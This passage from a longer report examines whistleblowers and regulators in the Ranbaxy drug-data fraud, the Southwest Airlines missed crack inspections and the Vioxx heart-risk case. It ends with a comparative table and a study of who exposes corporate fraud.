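The FDA inspected Ranbaxy's factory in Paonta Sahib, in northern India, from 20 to 25 February 2006. The timing suggests that Thakur's report prompted the inspection, but the FDA (2009) cited only its own inspections and Ranbaxy's audits in the letter setting out its case to the company.

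The inspectors found hundreds of stability samples in refrigerators. Ranbaxy had told the FDA it was storing samples at room temperature, or under harsher conditions that speed up decay, and had not mentioned refrigeration. Drugs generally break down more slowly in the cold. The logbooks did not record which samples were in the refrigerators, for how long, or why. Ranbaxy later estimated that 67 samples for American applications had been refrigerated for between 2 and 201 days.

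A testing backlog might be a fairly innocent explanation for the refrigerated samples, but it does not explain why Ranbaxy gave the FDA false dates. Staff put the samples in the refrigerators after taking them out of the test chambers, which a laboratory might do to preserve them until someone was free to test them. The FDA's warning letter of June 2006 complained that too few people were testing samples for stability, as FDAnews (2006) reported. In August 2006 the company sent corrected reports for several drugs, which showed that it had done some tests months later than it had claimed. It had also run tests supposedly done at 3, 6, 9 and 12 months on the same day, or within a few days of one another. After these corrections, Ranbaxy still submitted the false dates in its annual reports on two of the drugs.

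An insider was most useful for distinguishing fraud from carelessness. Inspectors could find a refrigerator full of unlabelled samples on their own, but they could not learn from it that the head of research had warned the chief executive about invented data, or that a board committee had seen the slides. A forged procedure would have reassured them. Thakur could also tell the agency that the problem covered most of the company's markets, which inspectors could not have established by visiting a single factory.

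The FDA could test the drugs instead of relying on Ranbaxy's records. It told journalists in 2008 that it had tested many products from Paonta Sahib and another plant, Dewas, between February and May 2006 and found that they met their specifications. The Pink Sheet's *Ranbaxy Stability Testing System Draws FDA GMP Warning Letter* (2006) reports that the agency also found reduced potency in batches of isotretinoin, an acne drug, before their expiry date. Both findings can be true, since a drug can lose some strength and still be within its limits. The tests are evidence in Ranbaxy's favour. However, a pill that passes today may fail a year later, and stability data are meant to predict that.

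### Eight years of enforcement

| Date | Action | Time since Thakur's 2005 report |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib | Less than a year |
| June 2006 | First warning letter about the plant | About a year |
| September 2008 | Two more warning letters, and a ban on importing more than 30 drugs from two plants | About 3 years |
| February 2009 | FDA generally stops reviewing applications with data from Paonta Sahib until it has checked the data | About 3½ years |
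| January 2012 | Court-enforced agreement requires outside audits and restricts sales from several Indian plants | About 6½ years |
| May 2013 | Guilty plea and $500 million settlement | Almost 8 years |

The FDA moved quickly at first, but the gap between its first warning letter and the import ban is harder to defend, because Ranbaxy admitted within about ten weeks of that letter that it had submitted false dates. In July 2007 the company's lawyer sent the agency the results of a wider audit. The auditors had found 2,257 errors in test dates and 1,385 in test results in pending applications, and another 1,676 errors of various kinds in 15 applications the FDA had already approved.

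Many of these errors may have been harmless. The company checked 129 of the refrigerated samples and said they all met their specifications, although all 171 reports on them had wrong dates. But in one application, the correction changed an impurity result from a pass to a fail. In March 2008, inspectors at another unit of the Paonta Sahib site found that employees had apparently signed manufacturing records on days they were not in the building. The FDA imposed the ban six months later.

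In early 2006, inspectors at Dewas, the other plant covered by the ban, had found only problems the agency did not consider significant. Either the plant got much worse in two years or the first inspection missed a lot.

The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had then. Vincent Fabiano, a former Ranbaxy vice president who had also spoken to investigators, thought the government had responded poorly. His criticism is most persuasive for the later years. In November 2011, after finding a "pattern and practice" of false statements, the agency let Ranbaxy keep its exclusive right to launch the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug taken by tens of millions of Americans. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth in six months, more than it would later pay in the entire settlement. A year later, Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained tiny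 glass particles. The FDA let sales resume in March 2013.

Two months later, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. It admitted selling adulterated drugs, failing to file required reports and making false statements to the FDA. Here "adulterated" covers drugs made under conditions that break the manufacturing rules, whether or not the pills themselves are bad. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million for civil claims, according to the Justice Department announcement summarised in HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

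### What patients took in the meantime

Ranbaxy admitted that it kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after the drug failed stability testing, and that it waited several months to recall a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, according to Getnick & Getnick's *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*. The delayed recall is more alarming because a patient whose epilepsy medicine is too weak may have a seizure.

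Nobody has established how many people the drugs harmed, and Eban doubts that anyone ever will. Harm from a weak drug is hard to detect because patients fail to recover for many reasons. When Thakur's young son had an ear infection in 2003 or 2004, his fever lasted three days on Ranbaxy's version of an antibiotic, then went away within a day of switching to the brand-name version. Thakur found this suspicious after he learned about the fabricated data, but the infection might have been clearing up anyway.

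The FDA's test results suggest that most of the Ranbaxy pills Americans took were probably adequate. Patients in poorer countries probably fared worse, since Thakur's team found the least genuine data there. An American import ban did not directly protect patients taking Ranbaxy's drugs in Brazil.

### How a qui tam suit works

In April 2007, about two years after leaving Ranbaxy, Thakur sued the company on the government's behalf. The False Claims Act allows such cases, called qui tam suits, against anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. The Act covered Ranbaxy because government health programmes bought its drugs. Thakur's lawyers, Stein Mitchell, say the drugs included HIV medicines for the US overseas AIDS programme.

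The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so at first only the court and the government know about it. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over the case, though a court can extend the period (Willett, 2026, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*). If the government declines, the whistleblower can continue alone. The defendant may have to pay three times what the government lost, plus penalties, and the whistleblower can receive up to 30% of the proceeds.

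Thakur got about $48.6 million, or about 21% of the federal share of the civil settlement, which was $231.8 million according to Law360's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013).

Money on this scale can change an insider's decision to report fraud. An engineer who expects to lose $3 million in future earnings by reporting would still come out ahead on average if the chance of winning $48.6 million were above about 6%. Protection against retaliation can at best restore what the engineer lost. Qui tam suits also let a case go ahead when the government lacks the staff or the interest. The government did not join a case against the drugmaker Janssen, but the whistleblowers' suit led to a $1.64 billion outcome at trial, according to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026).

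Thakur's case is weaker evidence that rewards motivate whistleblowers than the size of his award suggests. He wrote to the FDA under a false name well before he sued, so money was probably not his initial aim. The prospect of money may still have helped him find lawyers and keep going for six more years.

Critics worry that rewards distort what whistleblowers do. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit civil lawsuits, argues in *U.S. ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products LP* (2025) that people driven by profit will seek the largest fine a court will allow. Rewards may also give whistleblowers a reason to wait. If a company bills the government $10 million a year for worthless drugs, triple damages come to $30 million after one year and $90 million after three. A whistleblower with a 20% share would gain $12 million by keeping quiet for two more years. The law partly counters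 this by blocking later suits based on the same facts, so anyone who waits risks losing the reward to a colleague.

The seal can also delay warnings. Thakur's suit stayed secret for just over six years, compared with the standard 60 days, and patients and doctors could not read his detailed account of how the company fabricated data until the seal was lifted. But the seal did not stop the FDA from publishing its warning letters or banning imports, and the Justice Department disclosed the outlines of the fraud in a 2008 court filing. Thakur had also contacted the FDA before he sued. A sealed suit would do more damage if it were the only warning and the lawyers handling it were slow to tell the safety regulator.

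### Safety complaints that the Act does not cover

The False Claims Act deals with financial fraud, so someone who reports a danger without connecting it to fraud may get nothing from it. In September 2020 Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three of the sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and then told the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day.

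Jackson brought a qui tam suit on the government's behalf, alleging among other things that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data. The government at first declined to join, but later intervened to have the suit dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit and that litigating them would burden the agencies. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal. No court tried her allegations, so the case did not determine whether the vaccine data were manipulated.

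She also lost her retaliation claim. The court found the timing of her dismissal "suspicious", according to Sheppard's *Fifth Circuit* (2026), but she had not shown that her complaints were about fraud against the government or that Ventavia knew they were. An employee who reports a safety problem without calling it fraud could lose for the same reason.

### The constitutional challenge

Defendants have long argued that Congress cannot let private citizens sue on behalf of the United States. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed, in a Medicare billing case brought by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov. The judge held that whistleblowers in these suits act as officers of the United States and so must be appointed as the Constitution requires.

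The Eleventh Circuit overturned that decision on 1 September 2026. It reasoned that whistleblowers are not officers, because an officer must hold a continuing position, while a whistleblower's role lasts for one case and pays only if the case succeeds. Every other appeals court to consider the question has reached the same conclusion, according to Chenery's *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (2026). But the Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the Florida court to consider two further arguments, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) explains. These concern the constitutional clauses that give executive power to the president and require him to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

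Jackson's case supports the defenders of qui tam suits on this point, because the government was able to end a suit it disliked even after declining to join it. In a separate opinion, Judge Don Willett, who also wrote the court's decision, still questioned whether Congress can give the nation's claims to private citizens, according to *Suing the Government in the Government’s Name* (2026) on the personal blog A Plebe's Site.

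The Supreme Court may have to decide whether to strike down qui tam suits. Three justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have expressed doubts about them, and the court needs only four votes to hear a case. The Justice Department has defended the suits. If the court struck them down, an insider could still write to the FDA, as Thakur did, and the Justice Department could still sue a company itself, but a whistleblower could no longer continue a case that the department had declined.

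## Insiders at the regulator in the Southwest Airlines and Vioxx cases

Thakur wrote to the FDA because the agency did not know what Ranbaxy was doing. In other cases, a regulator's own staff find the danger but their managers won't act on it. At the FAA in 2007, a supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying aircraft that were overdue for crack inspections, and two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. At the FDA in 2004, managers resisted agency scientist David Graham's conclusions linking the painkiller Vioxx to heart attacks.

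### The inspections Southwest missed

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later issued orders, called airworthiness directives, that required airlines to check older 737s for cracks. An airline that finds it has not complied with a directive must ground the aircraft immediately. Under a 2004 directive, airlines had to inspect a 737's fuselage every 4,500 flights once the aircraft had made 35,000.

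On 14 March 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on dozens of aircraft. Scovel (2008), in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs*, put the total at 46 aircraft and 61,224 flights over up to nine months. Calvin Scovel was the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. On his figures, the average aircraft had made about 1,330 flights since its inspection was due, exceeding the interval the directive allowed by roughly 30%.

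Southwest told the FAA the next day but did not ground the aircraft, which made another 1,451 flights by 23 March, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of the planes landed repeatedly at airports where Southwest could have inspected them.

Nicholas Sabatini, the FAA's head of aviation safety, reported in *Critical Lapses in FAA Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) that when Southwest did inspect the planes, it found cracks in six. He explained that five had the type of crack the directive was meant to catch, which is why some accounts say five. The longest crack in Scovel's records was four inches.

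Southwest called the inspections "routine and redundant" and said the lapse was "never a safety of flight issue" (Occupational Health & Safety, *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine*, 2008). The airline also said Boeing agreed. Nobody was hurt, and engineers normally set inspection intervals with a margin, so Southwest may be right that none of the aircraft was about to break up. But it could not have known this before it inspected them for cracks. According to the directive, cracks could cause a panel to fail suddenly and the cabin to lose pressure.

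### How a supervisor let the aircraft fly

Douglas Gawadzinski was the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest. He encouraged the airline to report the missed inspections through the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which lets an airline avoid a fine if it reports its own violation. The violation must be unintentional, and the airline must stop it immediately and fix the underlying cause.

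Southwest reported on 19 March that the violation had stopped. Gawadzinski knew this was untrue, because he had given the airline permission to keep flying the aircraft. He accepted the report anyway, and the rules did not require a manager to review it. To fix the problem, Southwest proposed to counsel its staff on reviewing documents properly and add one employee. In February 2008 it reported missing the same inspections on three more aircraft. It found another in March, after Scovel's staff asked it to check its figures.

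Sabatini defended the programme, recalling that airlines used to hide their mistakes from the FAA for fear of punishment, so a problem fixed at one airline could go unnoticed at others. This is a good argument for voluntary disclosure, and Scovel also supported the idea in principle. But unlike NASA's reporting system for pilots, this programme sent reports to the official who was supposed to enforce the rules. At Southwest, that official could also waive the penalty, and nobody checked the decision.

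The FAA office and the airline had become very close. An inspector who reported to Gawadzinski left the agency in September 2006 and within two weeks was managing Southwest's compliance with airworthiness directives and its voluntary disclosures. The FAA described the companies it regulated as customers. FAA inspector Charalambe "Bobby" Boutris said Southwest managers had threatened to have him removed with a phone call.

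### Boutris and Peters

Boutris's testimony appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008). He had complained about Southwest's maintenance records since 2003, and in January 2007 Gawadzinski finally assigned him to inspect how the airline managed airworthiness directives. Southwest asked for a different inspector. On 26 February Boutris told the airline he would also inspect individual aircraft's records, starting on 15 March.

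Southwest discovered the missed inspections the day before Boutris was due to check its records. He believes the company checked them because he was coming. He can't prove this, but the timing is consistent with it and suggests that a determined inspector can prompt a company to look for problems before he arrives.

On 22 March, Boutris saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway airport repairing a crack in a Southwest aircraft that had flown the day before. He learned that it was one of the overdue aircraft and that Gawadzinski had let it fly. Boutris told the office manager, Michael Mills, who asked his superiors for an investigation. Another inspector, Douglas Peters, led the office's own inquiry until a team from elsewhere in the region took over.

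By then the FAA had been reviewing the office for more than a year, with little effect. Scovel's testimony gives the results:

| Review | What it found | What the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2005 | One questionable disclosure, and a damaging conflict between Gawadzinski and the office manager | Nothing |
| December 2005 | Gawadzinski had sent five mild letters where the rules called for enforcement | Nothing, as far as Scovel could find |
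| June 2006 | A "tense" relationship between the two men | Asked the manager for an action plan and recommended team-building |
| April 2007 | Southwest had flown aircraft it knew to be unairworthy, and Gawadzinski had condoned it | Moved Gawadzinski to another office |
| July 2007 | Gawadzinski admitted he should not have encouraged the disclosure | Asked for another review in September |
| October 2007 | Gawadzinski admitted knowingly letting the aircraft fly | Began enforcement against Southwest in November |

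The FAA therefore had the essential facts within a month of the flights, but took seven more months to begin enforcement. Its regional managers seem to have treated the dispute mainly as a clash of personalities. Sabatini later acknowledged that they had focused on the two men and ignored what front-line inspectors could have told them.

Gawadzinski explained his decision in the last review by saying he had felt that, politically, "grounding the SWA aircraft would have negative consequences for the FAA". An official who has overlooked a company's violations for years has a reason to hide the next one, because revealing it would also expose his own record. At Millstone, NRC staff who had known about the full-core moves for years were in a similarly awkward position.

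### Retaliation inside the FAA

Shortly after Boutris reported the flights, Gawadzinski passed on an anonymous complaint about Boutris, which he said came from a Southwest representative. The complaint was vague, and investigators never substantiated it. The FAA still took Boutris off his inspection duties for five months. The agency said this was customary during an investigation, but it never completely relieved Gawadzinski of his duties.

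Mills lost his post as office manager in May 2007. Peters testified that the new manager said he would hate to see Peters jeopardise his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA. In February 2008 someone delivered an implied death threat to the home of one of the whistleblowers.

Peters contacted the House committee's staff in July 2007. In August he and Boutris filed formal disclosures with the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblowing by federal employees. Regional managers learned that Boutris had gone to Washington, and by the end of September they had given him his job back and reopened the investigation. According to Peters, the FAA gave the committee its internal records only after the chairmen threatened a subpoena in October.

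One rogue supervisor can't explain all of this, especially since the FAA had treated another inspector in much the same way. In 2005 an FAA inspector at Northwest Airlines warned that the airline had not properly trained the mechanics it hired during a strike. In the strike's first two months, inspectors recorded 121 cases in which replacement mechanics lacked the knowledge or ability to do their work or fill in the records. Northwest complained about the inspector, and FAA managers moved him to office duties. The FAA's first review team knew about the 121 findings but looked only at training files. A second team confirmed some of his concerns, but the agency still told him they lacked merit.

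### The hearing and the changes at the FAA

Boutris, Peters and Mills testified at the House hearing on 3 April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine and ordered inspectors to check compliance with airworthiness directives at every airline. Boutris told the committee that the FAA had started these checks because of the hearing, and that airlines had taken hundreds of aircraft out of service as a result of the checks.

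Southwest settled in 2009 for $7.5 million, which would double to $15 million if it failed to make the agreed safety improvements, according to AviationPros. FlightGlobal reported that there were 13 improvements, some of which went beyond FAA rules. The initial payment comes to about $120 per overdue flight. The FAA was probably right to accept less money in exchange for changes, since Southwest's earlier promises had not stopped the violations and the airline would have to pay more if it broke the new ones.

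Sabatini apologised at the hearing and announced a new system for FAA staff to report safety concerns. Boutris was sceptical. He had already raised his concerns under his own name, and he pointed out that the agency's existing hotline sent complaints back to the regional office for investigation. A new hotline would fail in the same way if the people named in a complaint, or their managers, controlled the response.

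Scovel's recommendations addressed this better. He wanted an independent body to investigate inspectors' concerns, a second official to review each voluntary disclosure, regular rotation of supervisors, and a waiting period before an inspector could join an airline he had overseen. In 2011 the FAA barred airlines from using a former inspector as their representative to the agency until two years after the inspector had last overseen them. In 2012 Congress created an office that investigates whistleblowers' safety complaints and reports directly to the head of the FAA. The office is still part of the FAA, but an inspector's managers no longer control the whole investigation.

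### VIOXX and the first warning

The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's drug for arthritis and other pain, in May 1999. Its main advantage was that it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. The FDA said the original safety data, from about 5,000 patients on the drug, showed no increased risk of heart attack. Graham later told the Senate that a small Merck trial before approval had found nearly seven times the risk.

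Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR to confirm the benefit for the stomach. It gave about 4,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis a high dose of Vioxx and about 4,000 others naproxen, an older painkiller. The results, published in November 2000, confirmed that Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems. But the final count was 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group (about 0.5%) and 4 in the naproxen group (about 0.1%). The journal article included only 17 of the 20. Merck had told the FDA about the other three, so the agency had more complete figures than doctors who relied on the article.

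VIGOR had no placebo group, because patients would have had to go without pain relief. The trial therefore could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck said Vioxx was safe and naproxen was protective. To explain the whole difference between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The numbers were small enough that chance could have exaggerated the difference, but Merck's explanation still needed strong evidence. A 2002 study found that naproxen had no effect on heart attacks.

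In April 2002, about 17 months after publication, the FDA approved a new label. Kweder (2004) gave the agency's account in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*. The label described the higher rate of heart attacks compared with naproxen and advised against long-term use of the high 50-milligram dose. It also mentioned an Alzheimer's trial that had found no extra risk compared with a placebo after 14 months. The FDA did not put the heart attack risk in the label's "Warnings" section. Graham (2004) told the Senate in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

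### Graham's study

Graham was the associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. After VIGOR, he reasoned that a drug taken by millions could do enormous harm even if it only slightly raised the risk of a common illness. In 2001 he began working with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health organisation, to measure the risk in ordinary patients. The FDA paid for part of the study.

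According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, the researchers followed the records of 1.39 million Kaiser patients who had taken painkillers of this type. Of these, 26,748 had taken Vioxx and 40,405 had taken its main competitor, Celebrex. The researchers matched each patient who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with similar patients who had not, then compared the drugs the two groups had been taking, adjusting for other known risks.

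Graham reported the main results in August 2004. Compared with Celebrex, high-dose Vioxx multiplied the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death by about 3.7, and the low dose by about 1.5. A study like this can't fully rule out that sicker patients were more likely to get Vioxx. But VIGOR, which assigned patients at random to Vioxx or naproxen, also found a higher risk of heart attack with Vioxx.

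Graham planned to present a poster at a conference in France. It concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose of Vioxx. By his account, managers pressed him to change that conclusion and threatened to stop him from presenting the poster. He said the head of the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, suggested in an email that he change his conclusions because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose.

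Sandra Kweder, that office's deputy director, described an ordinary scientific review. She said colleagues had questioned the study's design and thought the data did not support a complete ban on the high dose, which the label already advised patients to take for no more than five days. She also said Graham revised his conclusions voluntarily. Both accounts could be partly true. Scientific criticism of a draft is normal, and Graham did present the poster, with a disclaimer. However, if Graham described the email accurately, it cited the agency's existing policy as a reason to change a scientific conclusion, which is not a good reason to change one.

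In the same month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September Graham met senior managers from both offices. He testified that none of them thought there was a Vioxx safety issue to deal with, and that one called his study "a scientific rumor".

### Merck's trial and the withdrawal

Merck was meanwhile running a trial called APPROVe to test whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps. This one did have a placebo group, and an independent board monitored its safety. The board decided to halt it, and on 27 September 2004 Merck asked to meet the FDA. The next day Merck told the agency it would withdraw Vioxx, and it did so worldwide on 30 September.

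In the results published in 2005, 46 of about 1,300 patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of about 1,300 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year, or about one extra event for every 140 people who took the drug for a year. This average is only a rough guide, because the extra risk seemed to appear after 18 months of use.

Merck's own trial, APPROVe, therefore led to the withdrawal. Graham gave his supervisors the first draft of his full report on the day Merck withdrew the drug, so the report can't have prompted the decision. His poster had already received press coverage, but Merck and the FDA both attributed the decision to APPROVe. Graham exposed how the FDA had handled the earlier evidence.

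### What the Senate heard

FDA managers tried to discredit Graham before the Senate Finance Committee's 18 November hearing by making anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group he had consulted, according to a Washington Post report summarised in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

Graham called the FDA "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx". He estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He said 30% to 40% of these people had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. He calculated the estimate by applying the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe to the number of people taking Vioxx, though people often attribute it to his Kaiser study. That study's report gave an estimate of nearly 28,000 cases,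 which he considered extremely conservative. The wide gap between the estimates shows that the toll is uncertain, but even the lower one is very large.

Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, defended the company's handling of the withdrawal, according to CNN/Money's *Merck, FDA grilled at Senate hearing* (2004). Merck did act within days of the board's decision, but that doesn't address the criticism that it should have acted on VIGOR almost four years earlier.

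Kweder said studies of ordinary patients had given conflicting results, and that long trials with a placebo group were the best way to settle the question. She credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". The agency had required Merck to monitor heart risks in its trials and submit the data, which helped. But Merck ran APPROVe to find a new use for Vioxx, and patients kept taking the drug while the question remained open.

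Graham objected to how much proof of harm the FDA demanded. To approve a drug, the agency usually requires about 95% confidence that it works. Graham said the agency then treated an approved drug as safe until someone proved, with 95% confidence, that it was dangerous. His best estimate for low-dose Vioxx, as published in *The Lancet* in 2005, was a 47% higher risk than with Celebrex, but the 95% range ran from 1% lower to 117% higher. By a strict reading of the FDA's standard, this would not count as evidence of harm.

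A much lower standard of proof would produce false alarms and deprive patients of useful medicines, and Vioxx did spare some people bleeding ulcers. But the FDA could have chosen a stronger warning, which needs less proof than a ban. Graham argued that the agency was slow to do this partly because the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later. His own office could only try to persuade the approving office. Delegated certification creates a similar conflict of interest in aviation, but at the FDA everyone involved worked for the government.

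### The powers Congress gave the FDA in 2007

Before the hearing, the FDA had announced a plan to strengthen drug safety. It asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, to study the system, and promised that a panel would examine serious disagreements among staff within 30 days. Graham expected little from another study. He said an expert panel in the late 1970s had recommended a separate drug safety body with full regulatory power, but nobody had created one.

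Congress went further in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. Before then, the FDA had to negotiate label changes with the manufacturer. It could threaten to withdraw the drug, but that was too drastic for most disputes. The Act lets the agency order a label change when it learns of a serious new risk, a process that takes about three months if the company resists. With this power, the FDA might have changed Vioxx's label more than a year sooner after VIGOR.

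The agency can also require a company to run new studies or trials after approval and restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a risky drug. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million for continuing violations. This is a weak deterrent for a bestselling medicine, since Vioxx earned about $2.5 billion in 2003, or $10 million every day and a half.

The Act also required the FDA to build a system that could search the health data of at least 100 million patients by 2012. Graham's study had taken almost three years and covered 1.39 million. A larger system can find a rare side effect sooner, and the agency doesn't have to wait for a company to run a trial.

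When Graham testified, managers at the Office of Drug Safety had not cleared his paper, although a journal had accepted it. A lesser-known provision of the Act addresses such delays by letting FDA scientists submit a paper for publication, with a disclaimer, if managers do not clear it within 30 days.

Congress did not create the independent drug safety office that Graham wanted, so the officials who approve drugs kept much of the power to decide whether to act on new risks. The power to order a label change would have been useful in 2001, when the FDA was negotiating with Merck, but it would have made little difference in September 2004, when, by Graham's account, the managers who could have used it saw no need for a change.

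## What the cases share, and what larger studies show

The cases from aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals differ in what the regulator knew, how quickly it acted and what happened to the person who spoke up.

| Case and hazard | Why the regulator had not acted | Who raised it, and with whom | Time to action | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX: software that relied on one sensor | Boeing staff apparently did not pass on a worrying simulator test | Engineers, with colleagues. Nobody is known to have told the FAA | Over 3 years from the first question to the grounding, after two crashes | Colleagues reassured them |
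| 737 MAX factory: tired, rushed workers | The warnings stayed inside Boeing | Ed Pierson, a manager, with Boeing's leaders and later the FAA | About 20 months from his first email to an FAA interview | Retired early |
| Boeing 787: gaps at joints in the body | Boeing said its tests showed no danger | Sam Salehpour, an engineer, with the FAA and then the Senate | The FAA investigated and let the 787 keep flying | Said managers threatened and moved him |
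| Millstone: fuel moved to a pool too early | The company misreported waiting times, and inspectors did not check them | George Galatis, an engineer, with managers and then the NRC | About 3 years from his first warning | The NRC discussed his allegations with his employer |
| Fukushima Daiichi: hidden cracks | The plant's owner, TEPCO, kept false records | Kei Sugaoka, a contractor's inspector, with the trade ministry | About 2 years | The ministry gave TEPCO papers that identified him |
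| Ranbaxy: invented drug data | The company filed false test results | Dinesh Thakur, a manager, with the FDA under a false name | Under a year to an inspection, about 3 years to an import ban | Left before writing to the FDA, and later received $48.6 million |
| Southwest Airlines: missed crack inspections | An FAA supervisor let the aircraft fly | FAA inspectors Boutris and Peters, with managers and then Congress | About 8 months | The FAA took Boutris off inspections for five months |
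| Vioxx: heart attacks | FDA managers doubted the evidence | David Graham, an FDA scientist, with managers and then the Senate | Merck withdrew the drug within two months, because of its own trial | Said managers pressed him to change his conclusions |

Nearly everyone in the table first raised the problem inside their own organisation. At the companies, acting on the warning would usually have meant expense or delay. Boeing would have had to slow its factory, Millstone's owner to keep a reactor shut for longer, and Ranbaxy to wait for real test results. Even well-meaning managers in that position can find reasons to doubt the person complaining.

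Reporting to the regulator rarely settled the matter either. The FAA interviewed Pierson only after members of Congress pressed it to, and it reopened the Southwest investigation after managers learned that Boutris had gone to Washington. Japan's regulator learned little from TEPCO until General Electric searched its own files.

### Missing, false and ignored information

With the 737 MAX, the FAA lacked information that Boeing's staff had. A phone call from any engineer who knew about the simulator test might have led the agency to ask better questions. A clear legal duty to report such results might also have worked, without depending on anyone's courage.

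A reporting duty would have done much less at TEPCO or Ranbaxy, which were already filing reports that contained false information. Insiders are hardest to replace in such cases, unless the regulator can find evidence that the company doesn't control, such as General Electric's files on the Fukushima reactors.

In the Southwest and Vioxx cases, agency managers had the evidence and did not act on it. Sending them more would have achieved little. Boutris, Peters and Graham needed someone with power over their agencies, and they found it in Congress.

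Real cases can involve more than one of these problems. At Millstone the company misreported how soon it moved the fuel, but NRC inspectors worked on the site and could have read the logs. The FAA did not know enough about the MAX when it certified the aircraft, but by December 2018 it knew a great deal and still let the aircraft fly.

Eight well-known cases can show how a warning succeeds or fails, but they can't show how often insiders expose wrongdoing, how often they are right, or how often employers punish them. The larger studies of these questions mostly cover financial fraud rather than safety hazards, but their numbers are still useful because companies have similar reasons to hide both.

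### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, then removed suits against smaller or foreign companies, dismissed suits, and suits settled for less than $3 million. For each remaining case, they went through about 800 news articles to find who started the events that exposed the alleged fraud.

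The researchers credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the accounting fraud at Enron, an energy company, although the press usually calls Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, the whistleblower.

In 152 of the 216 cases, somebody other than the company's own management or board brought the fraud to light.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
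| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Employees were the largest group, but about five in six of these frauds came to light in some other way. As a share of all 216 cases, employees exposed only about one in eight. The true figure may be higher, because a journalist who gets the credit may have had a secret tip from someone on the inside. (A 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues put employees at 19% and auditors at 14%, so readers may come across either set of figures.)

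Industry regulators exposed almost twice as many frauds as the SEC, whose job is to police this kind of fraud. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily each can get information. An agency that already inspects a company for other reasons may come across a fraud, while the SEC has to go looking for one. Employees have the same advantage as industry regulators. In one of the paper's examples, an employee of Northeast Utilities, Millstone's owner, discovered misconduct while trying to maintain safety standards.

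The paper also has evidence on whether rewards work, because qui tam suits are mainly useful in industries that sell to the government. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues checked whether employees simply report more in regulated industries or in companies with fewer layers of management. Rewards did not seem to attract bad claims, since a smaller share of lawsuits were frivolous in health care than in other industries. But the whole sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a few more or fewer cases would noticeably change the 41% and 14% figures.

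After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which included protection for employees who reported fraud. The researchers found no evidence that this protection had any effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, which is consistent with a new standard that gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. The data end in 2004, so the law had little time to work, and employees may not have known about it or trusted it yet. Still, protection against retaliation is the main thing American law offers a worried engineer in aviation or nuclear power, and this study provides no evidence that it is enough.

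### Where the 40% figure comes from

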